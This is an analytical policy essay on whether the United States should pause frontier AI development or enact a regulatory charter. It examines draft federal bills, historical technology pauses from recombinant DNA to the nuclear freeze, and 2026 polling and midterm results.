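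Scher and colleagues are especially worried about AI that can automate AI research, because it could find better training methods that make up for limits on chips. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to automate, so progress on research as a whole may have sped up less.

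The obvious reply is that a limit set without evidence may stop safe work. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid training above 10^24 operations, though they admit that nobody knows what scale is dangerous. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Anyone has been able to download both models since 2025, and no catastrophe has followed, but the treaty would forbid companies to train new models on that scale.

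They argue that the limit should be low because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit after about 15 months, so they would also restrict some research.

The case for stopping early is strongest for AI that improves itself, since its abilities could grow faster than evaluators, officials and judges could respond. The case is much weaker for AI that could help someone make biological weapons, because evaluators can test for that directly and the person would still need time and a laboratory. A charter could reasonably require advance permission for self-improving AI and use a suspension power for the biological weapons risk.

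### A weak charter that stays

A charter too weak to stop anything cannot replace a pause, and a weak federal law could also remove the protection that states provide. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* (Quartz) reports Amodei's objection that the ban without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

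In June 2026, Anthropic still held that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law (*Advanced AI Framework*, 2026). Its draft bill, which became public in October, would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, thinks the draft is weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. He argues that it should not override state law at all by Anthropic's own standard.

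Calvin's main criticism is of how two provisions would work together. One appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, leaving only the federal government with that power. The other sets a high bar for the federal government to use it. He concludes that the country would be less protected against catastrophe than it is under existing law. Eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked for a halt to further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin reads the draft correctly, a state that won such an order might be unable to enforce it.

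Cimino answers that the draft translated the June framework for a few congressional offices and does not contain everything Anthropic wants. The company plans to revise the language on state law, and he wants it to be clearer that states could still regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He says the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from California law, but agrees that they should probably be reconsidered now. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has not yet worked out how to stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

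Cimino also maintains that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but this assurance is harder to reconcile with reports of the text. According to Business Today, the draft would bar Commerce from shutting down a model on its own and bar every other federal agency from doing so at all. A company facing another order like the one in June could use those provisions to fight it.

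Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed, so it is too simple to dismiss the draft as a company writing its own rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a reply to Calvin in which Amodei claims that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that is unlikely ever to stop its own models.

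The FRONTIER Act has gaps that could have arisen without any company's influence. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, so a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would be exempt. Anthropic's June framework was better here. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it would cover developers of very large models that had either high revenue or high research spending.

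The regulator could also raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10^25. The new model would fall outside the act, and only Congress could change the act to cover it.

### Passing an imperfect law and mending it

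Bullock makes the best case for accepting a flawed law. He thought the Great American draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too many state laws. If that were fixed, he would accept weaknesses in its audits and whistleblower protections, because the Commerce Department could improve the audits by writing detailed rules, and a future administration that took the danger more seriously would already have a legal structure to work with.

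Without such rules, a company can comply without saying much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which satisfies California's law with only a general account of how it manages risk. A federal agency able to set minimum standards could demand more. He also believes California, New York and Illinois are less able than the federal government to run a complicated system of audits.

Obernolte and Trahan improved their own proposal within weeks of releasing the Great American draft, shortening the reporting deadline and adding emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. They could change a draft without a vote, but amending a statute takes a new majority, and companies comfortable with the first version will oppose a stricter one. When the European Union amended its AI Act, a major result was to postpone duties.

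Courts might also change a charter by striking down parts of it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* warns that companies could challenge the Great American draft's transparency and audit duties as forced speech. If they won, judges would normally leave the rest of the law in place, including its three-year override of state law. The country would then have neither the federal duties nor the state ones. Congress could prevent this with a clause that ended the override if a court struck down the duties. With such a clause, and an override that expired after a few years, an imperfect charter would be much less risky.

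### Between a charter and a pause

Some of the people who wrote the existing state laws doubt that legislation will be fast enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, including Bores and SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They asked all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with outside parties able to verify compliance. They wrote that the companies should work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress in capability.

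The five did not see this as a substitute for legislation. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act and wanted the companies to act in the meantime. Because they sponsored the country's three strongest frontier AI laws, their view is significant evidence that the kind of charter states have passed so far does not make slowing down unnecessary. Without government support, however, their remedy would run into the antitrust problem.

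Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, took a middle position the same day. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. He opposes a permanent American ban on research into superhuman AI, which he thinks is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also finds the bill's approach to measuring AI against human ability naive, given how hard that is to do.

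Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Before building systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, developers would have to show a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could keep those systems under control. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet and a reason to do the research needed to meet it.

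Aguirre's wording would reverse the burden of proof. With a suspension power, development continues unless the government can show danger, so a dangerous model gets through if tests miss the danger. Under his rule, a developer would have to wait if tests were inconclusive, so the unreliability of today's tests would count against the company. The authority would also have to exist before work could proceed. If no developer could currently provide high assurance, the rule would halt the most advanced work everywhere it applied, though each company could end its own halt by producing the evidence.

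## What happened when other technologies were paused?

In 1976, California banned new nuclear power plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste, and the ban is still in force. Geneticists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 but resumed most of them within a year. The British Parliament passed a strict law on embryo research without pausing the research first. The outcomes depended largely on who controlled the work and who could declare a pause over.

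### Geneticists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might escape a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them.

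As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. Some experiments would need bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No suitable strain existed, so the microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent about a year breeding one. The pause lasted seven months for most of the work and led to a safety technique that researchers might not otherwise have developed.

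The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but private companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977, but none became law. By then, experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and many scientists were lobbying against legislation. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

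In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied them. The following February, it passed an ordinance that made the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines binding in the city and added some requirements. Many supporters of an AI pause want the same sequence of a pause followed by binding law, which took Cambridge only seven months. But the NIH had already written the technical rules, and the council could pass an ordinance far more easily than Congress can pass a statute.

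Berg and his fellow signatories ran laboratories that did this work, so they could stop much of it themselves. Most signatories of the 2023 letter on AI had no such control. The geneticists also depended on public grants and had almost nothing to sell yet, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and rivals. Even in genetics, compliance weakened as the commercial stakes rose. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

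### Embryo research continues while Parliament decides

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1982, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. The committee reported in 1984 and recommended that a statutory body license fertility treatment and embryo research. It also recommended that researchers be allowed to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days, about when the first structure of the body, the primitive streak, appears.

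Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock report. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It inspected clinics and approved research under guidelines based on Warnock's, but had no legal power to close anyone down. Its founders renamed it the Interim Licensing Authority in 1989, partly to remind the government that the body was meant to be temporary.

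Britain nearly banned embryo research in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have prohibited it. Supporters of the research used up the time available for debate, and the bill failed. Five years later, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old.

Continued research helped to change the result. Days before the vote in April 1990, Alan Handyside and his colleagues in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid a serious inherited disease. They had developed the test through embryo research. If Powell's bill had passed, members of Parliament would have had to judge the research without seeing one of its main benefits. A drawback of pausing first is that the pause also stops some of the evidence that might persuade legislators to end it. It can also stop research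 that would reveal dangers.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received royal assent in November 1990, and its licensing authority took up its powers in August 1991. Embryo research beyond the time limit became a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Warnock defended a fixed number of days partly because anyone could count them.

The 14-day limit was easier to accept because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab when Parliament set it in 1990. Two teams got to about 13 days only in 2016, so the limit barely restricted researchers for a quarter of a century. Congress could similarly set an AI limit well above today's models, which companies would probably resist less than a halt. But they might reach it within a year or two. The limit would also weaken as training methods improved, whereas 14 days still marks roughly the same stage of embryo development as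 it did in 1990.

The British timetable would be a poor model for AI. Parliament passed the act 76 months after the report. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling every four months, it would double 19 times in that period. Nobody knows whether growth could continue that long, but a committee could hardly foresee what its law would have to cover.

### Europe stops approving crops

European Union rules from 1990 required companies to get official approval before selling a genetically modified crop. Approvals stopped in late 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labelling these crops and tracing them through the food supply.

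No law imposed this moratorium. The five governments had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of the EU, and 26 were enough to block an approval. If the Council deadlocked, the European Commission could still approve a crop, but it chose not to. Companies kept applying, and officials left the applications undecided.

The EU then rewrote its law. A 2001 directive required stricter risk assessment and monitoring, and two regulations in 2003 covered labelling, tracing, and food and animal feed. In May 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for import, which ended the moratorium just under five years after the declaration. The moratorium is the clearest case of a pause that lasted until legislators had passed the laws they wanted. Companies also had a reason to accept strict rules, because they could not sell new crops in Europe without them.

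Governments continued to disagree over individual crops under the new law, and the Commission often had to decide. Import approvals became fairly common, but farmers gained almost no new crops to grow. A potato that the Commission approved for cultivation in 2010 was off the market within two years. In 2015, the EU let member states ban cultivation on their own territory even after a crop had passed the safety assessment. Companies that hope a strict AI law will let them resume work may find that approvals under it are as contentious as the law itself.

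The pause also led to a trade dispute. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006, after the moratorium had ended, a panel found that the EU had caused undue delay between June 1999 and August 2003.

European officials could pause new crops by doing nothing, because companies needed their permission. In the United States, AI developers do not generally need permission to train or release a model, so development continues when officials do nothing. A licensing charter like the one Representative Jayapal proposes would require permission, so a slow or hostile agency could halt much of the industry without another vote in Congress. People who support a charter as an alternative to a pause therefore have reason to examine what happens when the agency misses a deadline.

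### California's fifty-year wait

California's bar on new nuclear plants has lasted ten times as long as Europe's pause on crops. The legislature passed it in 1976, in two acts amending a 1974 energy law. According to *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the state may not permit a new plant until its Energy Commission finds that there is a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. Another condition concerns technology for reprocessing used fuel rods. The acts exempted certain plants, and the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, now the state's only commercial ones, began operating in 1985 and 1986.

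The Pacific Gas and Electric Company challenged California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983. Nuclear safety was a federal matter, but the Court accepted that a state could refuse plants for economic reasons. In this case, the reason was that nobody could estimate the cost of dealing with nuclear waste without a permanent site for it.

California had little power to meet the condition itself. Federal law required the U.S. government to start taking used fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site, but legal, technical and managerial problems held up the project. The Energy Commission has never made the finding. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which opposes new reactors, says in Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) that the United States is "hardly any closer"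 to a solution than it was in 1976.

The headline of that article was premature, because a smaller version of the bill became law. In February 2026, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon proposed exempting advanced reactors from the moratorium, which Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) said would effectively end it. She cut the bill back to a study days before its first committee hearing in April, and opponents celebrated. The Assembly gave the smaller bill final approval by 71 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess new nuclear plants and recommend changes to state law, including to the moratorium itself. The 1976 conditions apply until the legislature acts on such a recommendation.

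The new act also lets public agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the moratorium. According to Calderon, the state's energy agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 clean electricity plans because of the moratorium. Although California had not forbidden anyone to study reactors, officials saw little point in analysing plants that nobody could build, so the legislature had less information with which to reconsider. An AI pause could have the same effect unless the law imposing it also required regular studies of whether to continue it.

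Legislators' concerns have also changed. According to Penn's New York Times report, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026), they now worry less about used fuel and more about meeting the state's goal of carbon-free electricity by 2045. Calderon describes the 1976 decision as "a choice based on the technologies and needs of that era" in *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026). But the condition for lifting the bar concerns only waste and doesn't allow for a change in priorities.

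New Jersey had a similar bar from the 1970s and ended it in April 2026 without solving the problem of permanent waste disposal. The legislature instead required new plants to use modern methods of storing waste. Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* reports that lawmakers called the old standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier." A legislature can always change a condition that nobody can meet, so such a condition doesn't make a pause permanent. But changing it requires a majority, which took about fifty years to assemble in New Jersey and has not yet formed in California.

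California's bar on new nuclear plants supports Matthew Barnett's warning in the 2023 debate that a temporary pause might become permanent. However, American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s because of high costs and slow growth in electricity demand, so the bar may have prevented few plants. A state that refuses nuclear power can burn gas or build wind farms instead, and for decades few voters saw much reason to reopen the question. Pressure to end an AI pause would probably build much sooner, since companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the technology.

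### The seabed, with neither a code nor a moratorium

People are also arguing over whether to pause deep-sea mining or write rules for it first. Companies want to collect lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese from the ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining outside national waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has issued none for commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on a mining code, the detailed rules such contracts would need.

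Some governments want to finish the code so that mining can begin under supervision, while others want a moratorium, or "precautionary pause", until scientists understand what mining would do to deep-sea life. Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reports that the campaign group WWF counts more than 45 states in favour of a halt, after Mauritius, Mozambique and Congo joined them. Greenpeace counts 46, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*, which is slightly more than a quarter of the Authority's 172 members. Both counts come from campaigners, and governments differ in how long and how firm a halt they want.

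The Authority's council met from 13 to 24 July 2026 and again put off the rules (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). The annual assembly of all members also ended without agreement on a code. Supporters of a mining code and supporters of a moratorium can easily block each other, because the council must adopt a code by consensus and a moratorium would need far more votes in the assembly than its supporters have.

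This deadlock works as a pause, though an insecure one. In 2021 Nauru, an island state that sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the code, after which it would have to consider mining applications even if the code wasn't finished. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline, and its members have argued since then about whether they could approve a mine without a code. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, claims that members had reached a basic consensus against approving one. The council did say in 2023 that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules, but that was a policy statement, not a treaty.

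Meanwhile, the United States, which has not joined the convention, has begun to license mining on its own. President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits in April 2025. In January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. Global Times reports that more than a dozen applications were under review before the July meetings. The government has also proposed lease sales on its own continental shelf, one off American Samoa in November 2026, although the territory's governor called mining premature, and another off the Northern Mariana Islands on 16 December, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

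The Authority has found it hard to respond. Its assembly's agenda included a request for an international tribunal's opinion on mining by countries outside the convention. But WWF complained that the assembly's only major decision, apart from the budget, was to admit mining companies as provisional observers. That suggests the request failed or was postponed. The Authority also extended the exploration licence of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, even though the parent company is seeking American permission to mine.

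The members who want a moratorium and those who want a code have both lost ground to the United States, which follows neither. A finished code would not bind the United States any more than a moratorium would, but it would give companies a lawful way to mine under the Authority's supervision. Still, a company that could start mining at once under American permits might prefer them to a strict international code.

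A treaty already gives one organisation control of the deep seabed, but no organisation has comparable authority over AI development. Commercial seabed mining has also barely begun, so a halt would mostly stop companies from starting, whereas an AI pause would interrupt an industry that already earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

### The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons

Irreplaceable has modelled its campaign for an AI freeze on the nuclear freeze movement, which never achieved the freeze it demanded. The defence analyst Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," published in 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Negotiators could work on reductions once the freeze was in place.

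In *Freeze AI!*, an article in *The Nation*, Lovely (2026) urges opponents of the AI companies to learn from the nuclear freeze movement. He attributes much of its success to a demand simple enough to understand without a technical education. In 1980, a freeze proposal won 59% of the vote in three Massachusetts state senate districts, including in places that Ronald Reagan carried. Later freeze votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all of them passed. On 12 June 1982, an estimated one million people marched in New York. The coalition included Catholic bishops, trade unions, retired admirals and people who just wanted a balanced budget.

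Rothman (2026) is much less impressed in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*. He calls campaigners for an AI freeze the technology's most dogmatic opponents and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who described the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity."

The record in Congress supports Lovely on the movement's popularity and gives Rothman some support on its results. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution would not have bound Reagan, and an amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. The Senate set a freeze proposal aside that October. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Most Americans told pollsters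 they wanted a freeze, but many of them voted for a president who opposed it. Today's polls on AI may also be a poor guide to how people will vote.

Reagan did, however, change his approach to arms control. In 1987, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation. He points out that Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war in 1982, when the freeze campaign was near its height. Henry Maar, whose history of the movement Lovely uses, also credits it with changing the politics of the arms race. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the main change to the winter of 1983–84 and attributes it mostly to Reagan's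 own growing fear of an accidental war after several alarming events, including a NATO exercise. If she is right, the movement mattered less, though it may have helped make Reagan more receptive.

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor estimates the influence of protest at 20–40% for Reagan's change of direction and 5–15% for the treaties that followed. These are rough guesses that archival evidence could not confirm, but they are consistent with the historians' view that protest probably affected what Reagan said more than what the treaties contained.

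The 1987 treaty also supports the strategic case against a freeze. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had hundreds of new medium-range missiles, many of them aimed at Western Europe, and NATO had not yet deployed its own. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given Washington nothing similar to trade for them. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, and under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But the deployment also made the confrontation more dangerous for several years, and Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, might have agreed to deep cuts without it. The freeze proposal did have this weakness, but many serious people supported it, and Krauthammer's phrase was too harsh.

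AI campaigners can draw only limited lessons from the freeze. Two governments owned nearly all the weapons, and their satellites could count missile silos. The weapons earned nothing from customers, while millions of people use AI every day and would want to know how a freeze would affect them. Forsberg also insisted that both superpowers stop together, which she expected to make her proposal popular. A pause imposed by Congress alone would lack that advantage.

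The dangers of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. People could agree to stop building missiles without giving up anything else, because a missile's purpose is destruction. But a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack may also help a hospital find flaws in its software, and a freeze would stop both uses.

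| Case | What stopped, and who stopped it | Condition for ending the pause | Law that followed | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientists put off two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | NIH guidelines; no federal statute | Private companies control the work |
| British embryo research, 1984–90 | No general pause; voluntary licensing | None | Act of 1990 with a 14-day limit | Developers would reach a fixed limit much sooner |
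| EU modified crops, 1998–2004 | Governments and the Commission withheld approvals | Rules on labelling and tracing | Directive of 2001, regulations of 2003 | U.S. developers generally need no approval |
| California nuclear plants, since 1976 | State legislature barred new plants | Approved means of waste disposal | Study ordered in 2026; bar still in force | Pressure to resume would be stronger |
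| Deep-sea mining, now | No commercial mining under the Authority while members disagree | Disputed | No mining code yet | No treaty body controls AI |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Nothing; the campaign failed to get a freeze | Reductions were to follow the freeze | Treaty of 1987, with disputed credit | Companies develop AI and sell it to the public |

Hand-picked cases like these show what can happen but not how often. People remember Asilomar because it went well and California's bar because it has lasted so long, but they rarely cite pauses that ended quietly or that nobody agreed to. To estimate how often a pause leads to good law, a researcher would have to start with every technology that somebody seriously proposed to pause, including the forgotten ones.

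## How much public deliberation should come before the law?

During its 1976 halt to genetic experiments, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a panel of residents. The panel recommended letting the work continue with extra precautions, and the city council largely followed its advice. Congress has not tried anything like this for AI. Supporters of a pause and supporters of a charter both claim public backing, based mostly on polls and one election.

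### What each kind of public input can settle

"Democratic input" can mean elections and opinion polls, legislative hearings, public comment on draft rules, or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. These methods take very different amounts of time and answer different questions.

Elections decide who makes the law, and Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. The United States has no national referendum, so voters cannot decide on a pause directly. Pollsters can ask them about a pause within days, but most will answer without having studied the subject. Polls can show that people are worried and would accept strict rules, but not where Congress should set a compute threshold.

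A congressional committee can arrange a hearing in a few weeks and compel executives to testify under oath. That is a good way to find out what companies would rather keep quiet, such as how long a break-in went unnoticed. But the committee's leaders choose the witnesses, and nobody has to act on the testimony.

Public comment usually comes after Congress has passed a law, when an agency writes the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally has to publish a draft, take written comments, often for 30 to 60 days, and respond to the significant ones. The process often takes more than a year. A 60-day comment period would use a third of the time the FRONTIER Act allows for its rules on licensing evaluators. Comments can improve a definition or a deadline, but they come too late to affect whether Congress passes the law. Under the Sanders and Casar bill,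 people would comment while advanced development was halted, whereas under the FRONTIER Act development would continue.

For a citizens' assembly, organisers draw lots to choose a group that resembles the population. The members question experts, discuss the subject over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll is usually shorter and larger, and researchers survey the participants before and after the discussion to measure how their opinions change. Either can easily take six months to organise and run. Both show what people think once they know more, but legislators are free to ignore the results.

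### Who gave permission?

Some people argue that by building advanced AI, companies are already deciding whether it should exist. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, published in 2023, criticizes a handful of chief executives for deciding on everyone's behalf that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI smarter than a human, should exist. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox that power was already so concentrated that people lacked "the option to collectively suggest that AGI should not be pursued." On this view, a pause would let the public choose while it still can.

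The democratic argument for a halt relies on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It isn't enough that nobody voted for AI, because nobody votes on most inventions. The principle is a good reason to object if a company might build something that could kill people who never agreed to the risk, or put most of them out of work, but a much weaker reason to stop the next modest improvement to a chatbot. The argument therefore supports a halt to superintelligence better than a halt to all frontier work.

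The principle also applies to people whom a pause would harm, such as patients waiting for a treatment that better AI might help to find. Many of them live in other countries and aren't represented in Congress. AI development has also had some electoral backing, since Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI in the name of innovation. That mandate still exists, though the midterms make it look weak.

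Others argue that a pause is a grave decision because it would stop lawful businesses, so Congress should hold full hearings and debates and pass a proper law before imposing one. This is a fair objection to a halt that a president orders alone or that companies agree to in private. It does not apply to a pause that Congress enacts, because that pause would have gone through the ordinary process and would have the same legal authority as a charter. Opponents could still object that Congress voted too soon, but they could say the same about a charter.

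People who make this objection also tend to treat continued development as if it required no decision. But the same 41 senators who could prolong a pause could block any law, which would let development continue even if most voters wanted it to stop.

Neither argument settles the order, but together they suggest that the harder a decision is to undo, the more debate it needs. A six-month pause that expires by itself needs less debate than a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a duty to report accidents needs less than a licensing system that may last for decades. By the same standard, building an AI that nobody could switch off would need the most debate.

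### What the polls found

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the result does not depend much on the wording of the question. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% chose "too fast" over "about right" or "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* shows almost the same share in February, even though people could also answer "not sure" and 16% did. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

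Support for an actual pause is harder to measure. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September survey by Data for Progress in which 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported the proposal. But the pollsters described the pause and the permanent ban together, so the survey didn't measure support for either alone.

A CBS News/YouGov survey a week later, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that people wanted AI slowed down, but very few wanted it stopped completely. Most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The two results are compatible if people see a temporary halt as a way of slowing down. They may also mean that support falls when people are thinking about the downsides of a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63%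 saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries.

AI may also matter less to voters than their answers suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about.

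Supporters of a charter can cite the Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But voters have not clearly chosen Congress for the job. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% of voters picked the industry itself to oversee the technology, 26% picked state governments and only 24% picked Congress. About 4 in 10 people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

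| Poll | Date and sample | Choices offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026, U.S. adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, U.S. adults | Advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban together | 68%, 25% |
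| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Views on slowing or stopping AI, among other questions | Preference for slowing; very few for stopping |
| Bores's organisation | September 2026, 1,502 registered voters | Importance of 13 issues | AI last |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, about 20% |
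| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Whether government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% too little |

### What voters chose in November

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the non-profit Evitable, claims that the midterms gave Congress a mandate for a pause. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) writes that voters were objecting to more than electricity bills and new server farms, and that they want AI development itself to stop for a time. Landes disagrees because he thinks local voters were deciding on permits and costs, and that nobody should treat those decisions as a verdict on AI research.

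The local measures were a defeat for the industry. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, found that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 contests on 3 November (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

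Other reports give different numbers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 restrictions, but this confuses the 27 they approved with the 40 contests the industry lost. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* uses a consultancy's count of 44 approved restrictions. Landes's figure of about 33 out of roughly 45 was probably incomplete, since The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* had also reported "at least 33" local votes against data centres in an early count of 41 measures. Ballotpedia's figures are the best available because they list the measures by type and match its total for the year, 46 out of 47 (Chen, *Election results 2026*).

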